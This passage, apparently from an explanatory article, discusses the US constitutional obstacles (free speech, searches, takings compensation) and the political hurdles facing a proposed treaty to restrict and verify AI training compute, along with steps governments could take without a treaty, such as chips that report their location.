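In the United States, the restrictions on research would face a First Amendment challenge. Scher and colleagues point to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private citizen discovered it. It is unclear whether this rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Courts may also be less willing to uphold restrictions on AI research than on nuclear weapons research, because AI research has many more peaceful uses. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code, which is how researchers share most new training methods.

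The Fourth Amendment limits searches, so it could restrict inspections. Courts allow closer supervision of some industries. The government keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, for example, and meat companies cannot slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are on site. Courts might accept similar supervision of large data centres. A home or small office has stronger protection, and police would normally need a warrant based on evidence about that building. Electricity use of twenty kilowatts would be weak evidence that it held a cluster. The law Congress passed in 1998 to carry out chemical weapons inspections required a warrant whenever an owner refused entry.

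Moving or shutting down chips could also entitle their owners to payment. The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use if it pays fair compensation, and Scher and colleagues suggest this as a legal basis for consolidation. At $31,000 for each H100-equivalent, buying the roughly one million with no known owner would cost about $31 billion, and the government would have to find them first. The cost would rise if courts also compensated owners who kept their chips but had to switch them off.

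These obstacles concern American law, and the treaty would need similar legislation in nearly every country. Governments in countries with weaker courts could impose the controls more easily, but citizens there would have less protection if officials abused them.

### Political support

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and Barnett thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept such intrusive verification today. The American and European laws described earlier require reports and safety measures from large developers, but none bans a training run because of its size or requires owners to register small clusters. President Trump's order on testing new models expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

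The best precedent for a change of mind is the START treaty of 1991, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted hundreds of inspections of nuclear sites despite their deep distrust of each other. But both governments already feared nuclear war, and missiles are much easier to count than chips. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with smaller steps. The United States and China would first exchange information about their data centres and give notice of major training runs, and later negotiate limits and test ways to verify them.

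Barnett also recommends steps that governments could take without a treaty. New AI chips could be designed to work only if they had securely reported their location. Governments could also limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent from large cloud companies, which would keep more chips where officials could find them. A university group that wanted to own sixteen chips would then have to rent them from a cloud company, which could cut off its access.
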